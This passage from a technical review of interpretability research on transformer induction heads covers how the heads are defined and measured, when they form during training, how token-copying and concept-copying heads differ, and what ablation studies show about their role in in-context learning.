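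The theorem is about how a one-layer model's size must grow with the length of the text, and it does not rule out one-layer induction at the sizes people use. A single layer with GPT-2 small's 12 heads and width of 768, at 16 bits per number, has $hmp$ = 147,456. That is far more than the 511 bits Alice needs to send for a text of 1,023 tokens, about the longest GPT-2 accepts. The missing mark is a better explanation of why small one-layer language models lack induction heads. Training may also be an obstacle. Sanford and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which one-layer models had difficulty learning the task and two-layer models learned it.

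*How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) proves that two layers with one head each and no MLPs can implement basic induction. The first head can use only relative position, and the second only content matching. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) extends the result to heads that match the last $k$ tokens instead of one, for any $k$. Earlier constructions with one head per layer used three layers for this.

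A small change to the architecture also removes the need for a second layer. In their "smeared key" models, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, replaced each key with a learned mixture of itself and the key before it:

$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

Here $\sigma(\alpha)$ is a learned number between 0 and 1. The mixture adds information about the previous token to the key at "Dursley", so a single layer can match that token.

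### The test on random tokens

On ordinary text, a head that attends from "Mrs" to "Dursley" might be using general knowledge about titles and surnames. Researchers rule this out by giving the model the same sequence of random tokens twice in a row. Statistics from training can't help with random tokens, so the model can predict the second copy only by using the first.

For a sequence of $N$ random tokens written twice, the prefix-matching score is the average attention that each token in the second copy gives to the token that followed its first occurrence:

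$$\text{prefix-matching score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=N+1}^{2N} A_{i,\;i-N+1}$$

An ideal induction head scores 1. A head that spread its attention evenly over all earlier positions would score about 0.014 with $N$ = 50, the length used in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025).

This score covers only where the head attends. For the copying half of the definition, Wang and colleagues measured what the head writes. If $h_i$ is the head's output at position $i$ and $u_B$ is the final matrix's vector for the token $B$ that should come next, the head's direct contribution to the right logit, averaged over the second copy, is:

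$$\text{copying score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=N+1}^{2N} h_i \cdot u_{B_i}$$

In GPT-2 small, heads 5.5 and 6.9 pass both tests. The second test is necessary because some heads, including the negative name-mover heads, lower the next token's logit on repeated random sequences. Some papers, including *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024), use the eigenvalue score for copying instead, so a "copying score" may describe either a head's weights or its output on particular text.

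In small attention-only models, Olsson and colleagues found that copying measured from activations correlated with the eigenvalue score. They also checked prefix matching against the weights. For each earlier head, they computed the matrix $W$ that links it to the candidate induction head and weighted that matrix by how consistently the earlier head attended to the previous token. They then summed the weighted matrices. The trace of the sum, which equals the sum of its eigenvalues, correlated well with the prefix-matching score. The link between attending and copying is looser in larger models, where *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) found a significant but noisy correlation between attention to the next token and a causal measure of copying.

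Published scores are not always comparable. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) defines prefix matching as attention from the second "Mrs" to the first "Mrs", not to "Dursley". Duplicate-token heads have this attention pattern. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) scores the two patterns separately, with an "induction" score for attention to the following token and an "anti-induction" score for attention to the same token.

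### One name for a behaviour and a mechanism

The random-token test defines an induction head by what it does, whereas Elhage and colleagues had described how such a head works. Olsson and colleagues changed the definition because they wanted to study models with up to 13 billion parameters, and MLPs make the weights of such models much harder to analyse.

Many people came to believe that researchers had worked out the mechanism of induction heads in large models, according to *Some common confusion about induction heads*, an essay by a researcher who had spent six months on interpretability at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Introductions to the subject often present the two-head circuit and then say that induction heads may account for most in-context learning, meaning a model's ability to use earlier text to improve its predictions. But the circuit comes from a two-layer model,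 while the claim about in-context learning concerns heads selected by their behaviour. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) still conflates the two, crediting Olsson and colleagues with tracing most in-context learning to "a pair of two consecutive attention heads".

The distinction matters because another mechanism can produce the same behaviour. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of this in GPT-2, which adds a vector for each position to the residual stream. In the Dursley example, an earlier head at the last "Mrs" attends to the first "Mrs" and copies its position, 1. The induction head's query then shifts that position forward to 2, so the head attends to "Dursley" without using a previous-token head. Both mechanisms would give the same result on the random-token test.

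A head that passes the test may also do something else on ordinary text. In GPT-2 small, name-mover heads 9.6 and 9.9 are in the top 10% for both prefix matching and copying, as are heads 5.5 and 6.9, so all four are induction heads by Olsson's definition. But when the model completes the sentence about Mary and John, 9.6 and 9.9 copy the answer, while 5.5 and 6.9 influence them through intermediate heads. The essay suggests that some heads do complicated work on natural text and fall back on induction when random tokens give them nothing else to use.

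The test can also miss heads. In a comment below the essay, its author describes an experiment on GPT-2 small that replaced the distant context in a head's input with unrelated text. Some heads with low induction scores depended heavily on that context, though what they do with it is unknown.

### Testing the simple account on real text

Redwood Research tested whether the two-head mechanism was enough to explain even a two-layer model. Adam Scherlis of Redwood describes a first test in a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper. Redwood replaced each head's attention pattern with an idealised one and measured how much this recovered of the performance lost when the head was removed. For the previous-token head, attending only to the previous token recovered 99%. For the induction head, attending to exact matches, or to the first token if there were none, recovered about 65%. Allowing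 the head to match two tokens in a row added another 10%.

Those tests specified where the heads attend but not how the induction head finds its target. Redwood's later experiments used causal scrubbing, which, like path patching, feeds unrelated text into the routes that shouldn't matter if a hypothesis is true. The model had two attention layers with eight heads each, and its induction heads were 1.5 and 1.6. The researchers used web text and considered only predictions after tokens for which induction generally helps. They measured loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the actual next token, so lower is better. The intact model's loss was 0.160, which rose to 0.213 when its induction heads received unrelated text. The percentages below show how much of that 0.053 difference each hypothesis recovered, first with only the query, key or value restricted and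 then with all three.

| What the induction heads may use | Query | Key | Value | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple account: the current token for the query, the previous-token head for the key, the attended token for the value | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Also the other first-layer heads, with their average attention to the current and previous tokens | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Also the last three tokens for queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
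| Also the actual attention patterns of the previous-token head and three heads that attend to copies of the current token | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Average patterns again, but with those three heads fixed on the current token for queries | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| Also a simple rule for when the previous-token head behaves unusually | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The simple account did worst on the query, partly because three first-layer heads, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, tend to attend to every earlier copy of the current token. At "Democratic", for example, head 0.2 attended to all earlier occurrences of that token. Since every copy has the same token vector, the head writes roughly what it would write if it attended only to the current position. The induction head's query therefore uses this second encoding of the current token as well as the original. This explains why the researchers could fix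 the three heads' attention on the current token and still recover 97% for the query.

The account also left out longer matches. If "Mr Dursley" and "Mrs Dursley" both occur earlier in a text, the tokens before "Dursley" help determine which continuation fits, so it helps if queries and keys carry the last three tokens. The previous-token head also doesn't always attend to the previous token. In "I've", where the tokeniser had split the curly apostrophe into two tokens, the head skipped the apostrophe and attended from "ve" to "I". It also behaved unusually after "a" and "an", and at full stops and "to". The rule in the last row of the table covers these cases.

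The measure can go above 100% or below zero, and it would be lower on all tokens than on the selected ones, so a score of 35% does not mean that the simple account is 35% true. *Some common confusion about induction heads* suggests that the two-head circuit is probably the best short description of these heads, but leaves open whether that description is mostly right with details missing or covers only a small part of what they do. Before seeing the result, some of the researchers who wrote the 2022 induction heads paper guessed how much the simple account would recover, and their guesses were roughly right.

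### When induction is the whole task

The simple mechanism appears in nearly pure form when training rewards nothing else. Muşat and colleagues trained a model with two attention layers, one head in each and no MLPs, on sequences of items and labels. At the end of each sequence, the model saw one of the items again and had to give its label. They made the weights readable by expressing them in terms of the tokens and positions they act on, instead of the residual stream's arbitrary coordinates.

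One stripe of large values dominated each matrix, and the three stripes match the three steps of the Dursley example. In the first layer's query-key matrix, the stripe ran just off the diagonal of the block that compares positions, so each position attended to the one before it. In the second layer's, it ran along the diagonal of the block that compares the current token with the token the first head had retrieved. In the output matrix, it linked each token the second head retrieved to that token's own logit.

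Muşat and colleagues then proved that training a simplified version of the model can produce only a few kinds of structure. The simplified model has $28D^2$ weights, where $D$ is the width of the vector representing each item or label. At a width of 64, that is 114,688 weights. Under their assumptions, 19 numbers describe all of these weights throughout training, whatever the width. The proof requires the weights to start at exactly zero, each training step to average over every possible sequence, and the data to have no preferred direction. It also uses an architecture that stores each head's output separately instead of adding it to a shared residual stream. Natural language and ordinary training satisfy none of these conditions exactly.

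In experiments by Muşat and colleagues, only three of the 19 numbers became large. $\alpha_3$ makes each label attend to the item before it, $\beta_2$ makes the final item attend to the label that carries a matching item, and $\gamma_3$ sends that label to the output. When they fixed the other 16 at zero and trained the model again, the induction head still formed, slightly sooner than when all 19 were trained.

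## When do induction heads form during training?

Induction heads form quickly and early in training. In Olsson and colleagues' models, they appeared between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, perhaps 1–2% of the way through training for the large models. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2026) saw them form much sooner in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*. Their small models differed only in batch size, context length and random seed, and induction heads began to form after anywhere from about 21 million to 426 million tokens.

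### An abrupt change

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 models through training. One measure was the token-loss difference, the average loss on the 50th token of a text minus the average loss on the 500th. Loss is in nats because it uses the natural logarithm. If one token's loss is 0.4 nats lower than another's, the model gave it about 1.5 times the probability ($e^{0.4}$).

Before the window, the token-loss difference was under 0.15 nats. By the end of the window it was about 0.4 nats, and it stayed there for the rest of training. Some heads' prefix-matching scores rose sharply over the same period. The loss curve also had a bump, a short stretch in which the loss fell faster than just before or after. One-layer models showed none of these changes.

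The final value was about the same in a two-layer model and one with 13 billion parameters. Large models predict better at every position, but they gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens, before the measure begins, so similar values don't mean that the two models use context equally well.

Predictions on individual words changed as induction would suggest. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, the model became much better at finishing "The Dursleys", which occurs several times. It became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

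### Same time, same cause?

Induction heads and the token-loss difference may develop together because a third change causes both. Olsson and colleagues suggest that this may be when a model learns to pass information between layers through the residual stream, which would make induction heads possible, along with any other mechanism that needs heads in different layers. More than 75% of the final token-loss difference develops in this window, but under this explanation induction heads would be responsible for only part of it.

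The timing evidence is coarse for the large models. Olsson and colleagues saved snapshots of those models each time the number of training steps doubled. In four of the six, only one snapshot falls inside the window when induction heads form, at about 4.3 billion tokens. The small models had 200 evenly spaced snapshots, so their curves are more convincing. Small models trained only on books went through the same change, so a quirk of one dataset is unlikely to be the cause.

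A better test is to change when induction heads form and see whether the token-loss difference shifts too. The smeared-key models were built for this test. Their mixed keys let a head at a later "Mrs" find "Dursley" without a previous-token head. If induction heads drive the improvement, one-layer models with smeared keys should also go through the abrupt change, and deeper models might go through it earlier. If induction heads are only one of several major causes, part of the improvement should come early and the rest at the usual time.

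The one-layer models went through the change, and the two-layer models did so earlier than usual. For small models, this is much stronger evidence than the matching curves, but it doesn't isolate induction completely, since smeared keys could help any computation that uses the previous token. Olsson and colleagues rate the experiment as weak evidence about large models, where other mechanisms may also contribute. Disabling the heads in a trained model tests their role in that model more directly.

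### Predicting the starting point

Aoyama and colleagues looked for a rule that would give the starting point before training begins. They trained models with 50 million, 125 million and 350 million parameters on 1 billion tokens each. They also used six models of up to 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a family released with unusually early checkpoints. For each model, they plotted the highest prefix-matching score of any head over training and fitted three straight segments to the curve: flat, rising, then flat again. The first bend was the emergence point. A regression on 35 models gave

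$$N = T\,B^{0.63}\,C^{0.38}, \qquad T = e^{13.26} \approx 574{,}000,$$

where $N$ is the number of training tokens before emergence, $B$ is the batch size in sequences and $C$ is the context length in tokens.

For a batch of 16 sequences with 1,024 tokens each, $16^{0.63}$ is about 5.7 and $1024^{0.38}$ is about 13.9, so the formula gives an $N$ of about 46 million tokens, or about 2,800 updates of 16,384 tokens each. Three runs with these settings averaged about 3,200 updates, or 53 million tokens, so the estimate was about 13% too low.

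A change in training settings can make induction heads form earlier when measured in updates but later when measured in tokens. Doubling the batch size reduces the number of updates before they form by 23% but increases the number of tokens by 55%. Doubling the context length reduces updates by 35% but increases tokens by 30%.

Predicted and observed token counts correlate at $r$ = .986 across models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters. This slightly overstates how well the rule predicts, because each count is the number of updates multiplied by the tokens per update, which is known in advance and ranges from about 500 to 2 million. Predicting the number of updates for models left out of the fit is harder, and the rule explained between 77% and 93% of the variance in that test.

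Model size made no detectable difference ($p$ = .97), but every model above 350 million parameters came from Pythia, and all the Pythia models used the same batch size and context length. The exponents are also uncertain. The exponent on batch size in the formula for updates is −0.37, but it averaged −0.47 when Aoyama and colleagues refitted the formula to six configurations with three random seeds each.

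### Enough repetition to learn from

No induction heads formed in models with contexts of 4, 8 or 16 tokens. More than 95% of texts of these lengths contained no repeated pair of tokens, so a head that continued repeated sequences would almost never have helped. The raw prefix-matching scores were misleading here because a head with only four tokens to choose from can give the right one a lot of attention by chance. Aoyama and colleagues calculated that a score would have to reach 0.72 to count as better than chance.

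To separate the effect of repetition from that of context length, researchers fixed the context at 64 tokens and varied the share of training texts with at least one repeated pair. More repetition made induction heads strengthen faster and end up stronger, but had no significant effect on when they began to form. When only 30% of the texts had a repeated pair, no induction heads formed.

They then divided repetition into two quantities. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the text. Reliability is how often a repeated token is followed by the same token as before. In the sequence A B C D E F A B E F, the last four tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 0.4. Only two of the four repeats are followed by the same token as before (A by B, and E by F), so the reliability is 0.5.

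Aoyama and colleagues trained 60 models on artificial text, keeping the word-pair statistics of English but varying these two quantities. With a frequency of 0.1, induction heads formed if the reliability was at least 0.3. With a reliability of 0.1, they never formed, even at a frequency of 0.9, because copying what came next last time is useful only if it is right often enough. Text with a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9 contains exactly as many repeated pairs as text with the values swapped, but only the first produced induction heads.

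### Fixing parts of the circuit during training

None of this explains why the change is so abrupt. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* studied this by intervening in the model throughout training. Its two-layer models saw two images, each followed by a label, and then had to label one of the images when it appeared again. Early on, the loss stuck at 0.69 nats, the natural logarithm of 2. By then the models had learned to choose one of the two labels they had seen, but not which one was right. The loss then dropped abruptly to almost zero.

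If several parts of a model have to work together, we would expect the loss to plateau and then drop suddenly. Suppose that training has to bring the product of three numbers, $abc$, up to 1, with the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(1-abc)^2$. Each step of gradient descent increases $a$ in proportion to $(1-abc)\,bc$. If all three numbers start at 0.1, this quantity is about 0.01, so the loss barely falls for a long time. As each number grows, it makes the others grow faster, and the loss falls faster too. If $b$ and $c$ are instead fixed at 1 and only $a$ starts at 0.1, the quantity starts at 0.9 and the loss falls smoothly from the start.

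The researchers applied the same idea to a model with one active head in its second layer. They fixed chosen activations at the values that a perfect induction circuit would produce and let the model learn the rest:

| Fixed from the start | Left to learn | What the loss did |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Abrupt drop, over about 200,000 iterations |
| The previous-token head's attention pattern | Everything else | Abrupt drop with a similar shape |
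| The previous-token head's pattern and output | Matching and copying | Abrupt drop, over about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying | The previous-token head and matching | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 iterations |
| The previous-token head and copying | Matching | Nearly smooth fall |
| The previous-token head and matching | Copying | Smooth fall |

They concluded that three parts have to develop together: the previous-token head, the matching of queries to keys, and the copying of the label to the output. Earlier explanations had focused on the first two and treated copying as easy.

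Copying can cause the delay. More image classes slowed only matching, and more labels slowed only copying, but either change postponed the drop in the full model. The paper suggests that a larger vocabulary could delay induction heads in language models for the same reason, though it did not test this on language.

### Does a longer context speed things up or slow them down?

Muşat and colleagues proved that the time to form an induction head grows with the square of the context length. When the context holds a large number $N$ of item-label pairs, the training time lies between two fixed multiples of $N^2$, so doubling $N$ roughly quadruples it.

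The proof follows the three weights that make up the induction head in this model. The output weight, $\gamma_3$, develops first, in a time proportional to $N$. Before training, the attention layers average everything in the context. The context holds $N$ items and $N$ labels, so the right label makes up only about $1/(2N)$ of that average, but this is enough for the model to start copying the label. The matching weight, $\beta_2$, develops next, in a time proportional to $N^2$, because the untrained first layer adds only a little of each item to its label. Once matching works, the previous-token weight, $\alpha_3$, receives a strong training signal and develops quickly. The previous-token head therefore forms last, although it acts first in the finished circuit.

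The proof assumes that only these three weights can change, that they start at zero, that all input vectors are at right angles to each other and that the answer always belongs to the last pair. In experiments with different values of $N$, the emergence time followed the predicted quadratic curve.

This is compatible with the finding that a longer context reduces the number of updates needed, because lengthening the context has different effects in the two settings. In ordinary text, a longer context gives the model more tokens to learn from in each update, and more repetition. In the web text that Aoyama and colleagues used, going from 64 to 2,048 tokens raised the frequency of repeats from 0.17 to 0.53 and their reliability from 0.07 to 0.17. In Muşat and colleagues' task, every sequence has one scored prediction and one relevant pair, so a longer sequence only adds distractors.

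Both effects may occur in language models. In one set of runs with contexts of up to 4,096 tokens, Aoyama and colleagues saw signs that the starting point moves later again at the longest contexts. They suggest that the benefits of longer contexts level off while retrieval keeps getting harder, but they have not confirmed this. If they are right, their formula holds only up to some context length.

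### Why studies report different starting points

Much of the disagreement between studies comes from their training settings, since token counts are hard to interpret without the batch size and context length. The choice of measure also affects when the heads appear to form. Accuracy on repeated random tokens improves later than the prefix-matching score, because it counts a prediction only when the right token ranks first. With a batch size of 512, the model seemed never to learn the task when judged by accuracy, but the average rank of the right token showed the usual abrupt improvement. Some models also have no checkpoint early enough to show the change. The first regular checkpoint of the OLMo models comes after 4 billion tokens, when their induction heads have probably already formed.

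These factors may not account for the whole gap between the two main studies. Olsson and colleagues used about 1 million tokens per update and contexts of 8,192 tokens, which implies batches of about 128 sequences. For these settings, the formula predicts that induction heads emerge at about 370 million tokens, far earlier than the 2.5 billion at which their window begins. Their context length is four times the longest used to fit the formula, so the prediction may not apply. The learning rate, which the formula leaves out, may also contribute to the gap. Olsson and colleagues raised it gradually over the first 1.5 billion tokens, so at 370 million their models were only a quarter of the way through this warm-up. Aoyama and colleagues raised it over the first 10 million tokens in the models they trained.

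## Do induction heads copy only exact tokens?

On repeated random tokens, an induction head can only copy exactly. If B followed A before, the head raises the score of B when A occurs again. Olsson and colleagues proposed that in large models the same heads also follow a looser rule, in which they find something similar to A and raise the score of something similar to what came after it. If A is an English word and the earlier text is in French, the result is translation. Later experiments found heads that copy meaning, but in the models tested these are mostly different from the heads that copy random tokens.

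### Three heads in a 40-layer model

The evidence for the looser rule came from three heads in a 13-billion-parameter model. All three had high prefix-matching scores on random tokens, but the translation head had a low copying score.

| Head | Prefix-matching score | Copying score |
|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Translation | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| Pattern matching | 0.94 | 0.69 |

Olsson and colleagues tested the literal-copying head on the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, with the opening sentences repeated at the end. The head predicted recurring names such as "Dursley", and then the repeated sentences in full.

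Olsson and colleagues gave the translation head the same text in English, French and German. At each word, it attended to the word in an earlier version whose meaning should come next. Its attention didn't move steadily through the earlier version, because the languages differ in word order and in how many tokens a word takes. Even when it attended to the right word, it didn't always directly raise the score of the translation. They guess that later layers do the remaining processing.

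The pattern-matching head was tested on lines that each followed one of four templates and ended with a colon and a number identifying the template. At the colon after "January bird", it attended mainly to the line "April fish", which has the same template, rather than to "grey bird", which shares the word "bird" but has a different template. On a range of similar problems, about 65% of its attention from the colons went to the correct positions. With four equally common templates, attention spread evenly over the earlier labels would put about 25% there. The paper lists this head in layer 8 in its table but in layer 26 in its text.

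Olsson and colleagues rate this evidence as showing only plausibility. They picked a few striking heads, tried them on a few tasks, and had no ablations for their large models. The examples show that one head can do both kinds of matching, but not how common such heads are or whether the model needs them to translate.

Literal copying may be a special case of a more general operation, just as translating English into English is copying. That would explain why one head can copy exact tokens and also match related ones. Alternatively, the head may always do the same simple matching, with earlier layers giving related words similar vectors. If those layers give "dog" and "chien" similar vectors, a head that matches vectors will match the two words.

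### Finding heads that carry a whole word

*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* searched directly for heads that copy meaning, using words that span several tokens, such as "waxwing", which is split into the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing". A head that copies one token at a time raises the score of "w", while a head that carries the whole word should also make "ax" more likely one step later.

The clean prompt has random tokens followed by "waxwing", then the same random tokens again, then "w". In the corrupted prompt, other random tokens replace the first half, so "waxwing" never appears and nothing in the text points to "ax". The researchers took one head's output at the position just before the final "w" in the clean run, and patched it into the corrupted run. The head's concept copying score is the average rise in the probability of the word's second token, $c_2$, over a set $C$ of 1,024 names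 and phrases:

$$\text{concept copying score} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C}\left[P_{\text{patched}}(c_2) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(c_2)\right]$$

For the token copying score, they replaced the word with random tokens and measured how much the probability of the next token rose. They call the heads that rank highest on this score token induction heads, and those that rank highest on the other score concept induction heads.

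The researchers scored every head in four models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters: Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b. The two scores were uncorrelated in Llama-3-8b and negatively correlated in the other three. When the researchers measured the same effect on the second of several random tokens, the largest value was at least three times smaller. This suggests that the heads don't make "ax" more likely merely by copying any run of tokens, whether or not they form a word.

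The two kinds of head also attend to different tokens. When Llama-2-7b is about to repeat "windowpane", which it splits into "window", "p" and "ane", token heads attend to "window" and concept heads attend to "ane". Earlier research suggests that models store the meaning of a multi-token word at its last token. The division isn't strict, because head 11.2 ranks third for token copying but also attends to "ane". Some heads may therefore copy the next "thing", whether a token or a word.

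Single heads had very small effects on the second token. Head 14.1, the top concept head in Llama-2-7b, raised that token's probability by 0.11 percentage points, and the second-ranked head's effect was about a tenth as large. A ranking based on such small effects needs a separate check, and ablating the heads in groups provides one.

### Paraphrasing instead of copying

The researchers gave each model a numbered list of ten words and a second list with nine of the ten answers filled in. Depending on the task, the missing answer was a translation, a synonym, an antonym or an exact copy. They then replaced the outputs of the top heads on one ranking with their averages over unrelated documents. In Llama-2-7b the results were:

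| Task | Concept heads disabled | Token heads disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Translations, synonyms, antonyms | Accuracy drops | Little change |
| Copying random tokens | Little change | Copying fails |
| Copying English words | Little change | Little change |

Some tasks depend more on one group and some on the other, but the model can copy English words through either. The paper takes its name from a psychological theory of reading, in which people recognise a word either by sounding out its letters or by going straight to its meaning. One patient with damage to the letter route read "canary" as "parrot", which is related in meaning but not in sound.

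Llama-2-7b made similar errors with its top 32 token heads disabled. Given a long sentence twice, it paraphrased it, changing "comments to his lines" to "comments on his lines" and moving "his fiery orb" nearer the middle. Llama-3-8b, with the same number disabled, turned a Python loop into an equivalent one-line expression.

These are selected examples, and the researchers chose 32 because it produced paraphrases without stopping the copying altogether. The other models preserved less of the original. In OLMo-2-7b's version, the writer rereads "his lines" instead of his own comments on them, and most of the second half of Pythia-6.9b's version does not come from the original. Only Llama-3-8b wrote code equivalent to the original.

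The ablations also separated the two kinds of head less clearly outside the Llama models. Disabling concept heads in OLMo-2-7b damaged the copying of random tokens, and disabling token heads in Pythia-6.9b damaged translation, synonyms and antonyms. The researchers say they have no good explanation for the Pythia result. They suggest that the two functions may still be partly fused in Pythia because it was trained on only 0.3 trillion tokens, while the other models were trained on at least 2 trillion. Checkpoints of OLMo-2-7b fit this idea, since some of its concept heads scored highly on token copying earlier in training. The pattern in Pythia's checkpoints was less clear.

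### Moving a meaning into another language

If concept heads carry meaning rather than spelling, their output should still work in a prompt that calls for a different language. To test this, the researchers gave Llama-2-7b five Spanish words with Italian translations and asked for the Italian word for "child". They then patched the outputs of the top 80 concept heads, out of the model's 1,024 heads, into a prompt that asked for a different word in Chinese. The model tended to answer with the Chinese word for "child".

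Something else must therefore determine the language, and part of it is function-vector heads, whose outputs summarize the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate. When the researchers patched these heads from a French-English prompt into a German-Russian one, the model kept the German prompt's word but gave it in English. The same patch from Spanish-Italian into Japanese-Chinese did not produce Italian, so this separation of word from language depends on the language pair. The concept heads and function-vector heads also overlap, with the same head ranking highest in both groups in both Llama models.

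Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, looked for the same division in the weights. They added up the output-value matrices of Llama-2-7b's top 80 concept heads and multiplied the model's vectors for individual words by the sum. If this transformation picks out meaning, Athens − Greece + China should give a vector closest to Beijing's. Such analogies worked 80% of the time with the transformed vectors and 47% with the original ones. The token heads' matrices did better on spelling, as in coding − code + dance = dancing. These findings support the patching result by a different method, though they come from the same research group and use the same model and ranking of heads.

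### When a token has had several successors

Even exact copying requires a choice if the current token has occurred more than once before. If a text mentions both San Antonio and San Francisco, a head at the next "San" has to favour one of them.

Saanum and Schulz (2025), in *Not all induction heads are created equal*, found that induction heads in the same layer can attend to different repetitions of a phrase. They gave Qwen2.5-1.5B a phrase from *Richard III* seven times in a row and plotted the attention of induction heads in layer 15. Head 15.1 attended most to the latest repetition, 15.6 most to the first, and 15.4 about equally to all of them. When they scrambled the third repetition, 15.4 almost stopped attending to it. They looked only at attention patterns, so the model's predictions may not depend on these differences.

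Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025), in *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, then ran ablations on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. They built long sequences by shuffling together repeated chunks that contain the same random tokens in different orders, such as "b c a" and "c b a". After "c", the right prediction is "a" in the first chunk and "b" in the second, so a head has to use what came before "c". In harder sequences, the chunks were also arranged into repeating groups.

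Some induction heads, which Saanum and colleagues call adaptive, became better at attending to the right successor as the sequence went on. These were mostly in later layers. Static heads, mostly in earlier layers, did not improve. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the difference also appeared in English text. After a sentence about seeing the Alamo and liking "San", the adaptive head 19.3 attended more to "Antonio" than to "Francisco", while the static head 2.3 attended to both about equally.

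Saanum and colleagues then set the output of every induction head they had identified to zero. The 0.5B and 1.5B models fell to chance on the synthetic sequences. The 3B model got much worse but stayed above chance, so it must have had either another way to predict part of the sequence or induction heads that the selection missed. When they zeroed an equal number of randomly chosen non-induction heads as a control, accuracy fell slightly or hardly at all.

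The control rules out the number of missing heads as the explanation. It is looser than the one Crosbie and Shutova used, because Saanum and colleagues don't report drawing the random heads from the same layers. The ablation also removed static and adaptive heads together, so it can't show how much of the loss came from removing the adaptive ones.

A smaller experiment gives more evidence about how the adaptive heads choose. When head 13.4, a previous-token head in Qwen2.5-1.5B, was disabled, head 14.3 in the next layer still attended mostly to successors but almost lost the ability to pick the right one. On the two-head account, it should have stopped finding successors, so it presumably gets the basic previous-token information from somewhere else. Saanum and colleagues suggest that previous-token heads in successive layers each pass information one position further, so that a token ends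 up with a record of several tokens before it.

In ordinary prose, the length of the exact match may not be enough to explain which earlier occurrence of a token a head uses. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (Oskin, 2026) examined all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B on passages from four novels. It found 107 that strongly favoured places where the current token had occurred before, and for 101 of them the preference grew with the length of the match. But a rule that always chose the longest match picked the same occurrence as the main copying heads only about half the time. In about a tenth of cases the heads picked a different one and were right, usually one where the preceding token did not match.

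### Is it still one kind of head?

"Induction head" still refers to a measurable behaviour on random tokens, but the number of heads that qualify depends on the criterion. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) required both prefix matching and copying, and only 7 of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct passed. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) argues for using prefix matching alone, on the grounds that nearly all heads can copy to some extent. Olsson's translation head easily meets the prefix-matching criterion, but its copying score of 0.20 might be too low if copying is also required.

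Researchers also use the name "induction head" for heads they found by other tests. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* gave Llama3-70B two examples of a pattern such as ABA, made of arbitrary tokens, and a third example to complete. The researchers looked for heads where patching the output changed whether the model filled role A or role B next, regardless of which tokens were in those roles. They call these symbolic induction heads. Across the model's heads, the score for this behaviour hardly correlated with the prefix-matching score ($r$ = 0.13) but correlated strongly with the function-vector score ($r$ = 0.82), so by that measure symbolic induction heads are function-vector heads.

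Olsson's three examples and the dual-route results are compatible, since a few heads do copy both tokens and meanings. But the rankings overlap little, which is evidence against using the random-token test to find meaning-copying heads in general. An ablation study that disables heads selected by prefix matching will therefore leave most concept heads working, so whatever the model can still do may depend on heads that other researchers would also call induction heads.

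## Do induction heads cause in-context learning?

Induction heads cause part of what researchers call in-context learning, but the term covers two abilities. One is predicting late tokens of a text better than early ones, which the token-loss difference measures. The other is picking up a task from a few examples in the prompt, which few-shot accuracy measures. In most of the models tested, disabling induction heads damages the first ability. Researchers disagree about how much it damages the second, largely because some induction heads are also function-vector heads, whose outputs summarise the task that the examples demonstrate.

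### Two measures that can come apart

In the prompt "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Egypt:", the examples demonstrate the task, but the model can't copy the answer, "Cairo", because it doesn't appear in the prompt. A model could have a large token-loss difference on ordinary text just by repeating names and phrases, and still fail on this prompt. Olsson and colleagues discuss both measures. They chose the token-loss difference because it doesn't depend on a choice of tasks, and accepted that it can't isolate any particular behaviour.

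The token-loss difference can also rise when a model gets worse. Suppose the loss is 3.0 nats on the 50th token and 2.6 on the 500th, a difference of 0.4. If damage raises these losses to 3.4 and 2.8, the model predicts both tokens worse, yet the difference grows to 0.6. Olsson and colleagues saw this in small models without MLPs, where disabling most heads other than induction heads raised the difference. Their explanation is that a model can often predict the same token from either general knowledge or earlier text, so when it loses some of the general knowledge, the earlier text improves its predictions more.

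### The first ablations

Olsson and colleagues ablated attention heads more than 50,000 times. In small attention-only models, almost all of the token-loss difference appeared to come from induction heads, from the time those heads formed until the end of training. Olsson and colleagues rate this as strong causal evidence that induction heads are the main source of in-context learning in such models. For small models with MLPs, they rate the evidence as strong that induction heads contribute to in-context learning, but only medium that the heads account for most of it.

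*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that, in eight small models, disabling the MLP in the same layer as the top induction head harmed the completion of a copied sequence at least as much as disabling the head. In Pythia-70M, the score fell by 2.16 without the MLP and by 1.41 without the head. A large drop after removing a head therefore can't establish that the head is the main mechanism. The result doesn't show that the MLP does the copying either, because an MLP is a much larger component than a single head.

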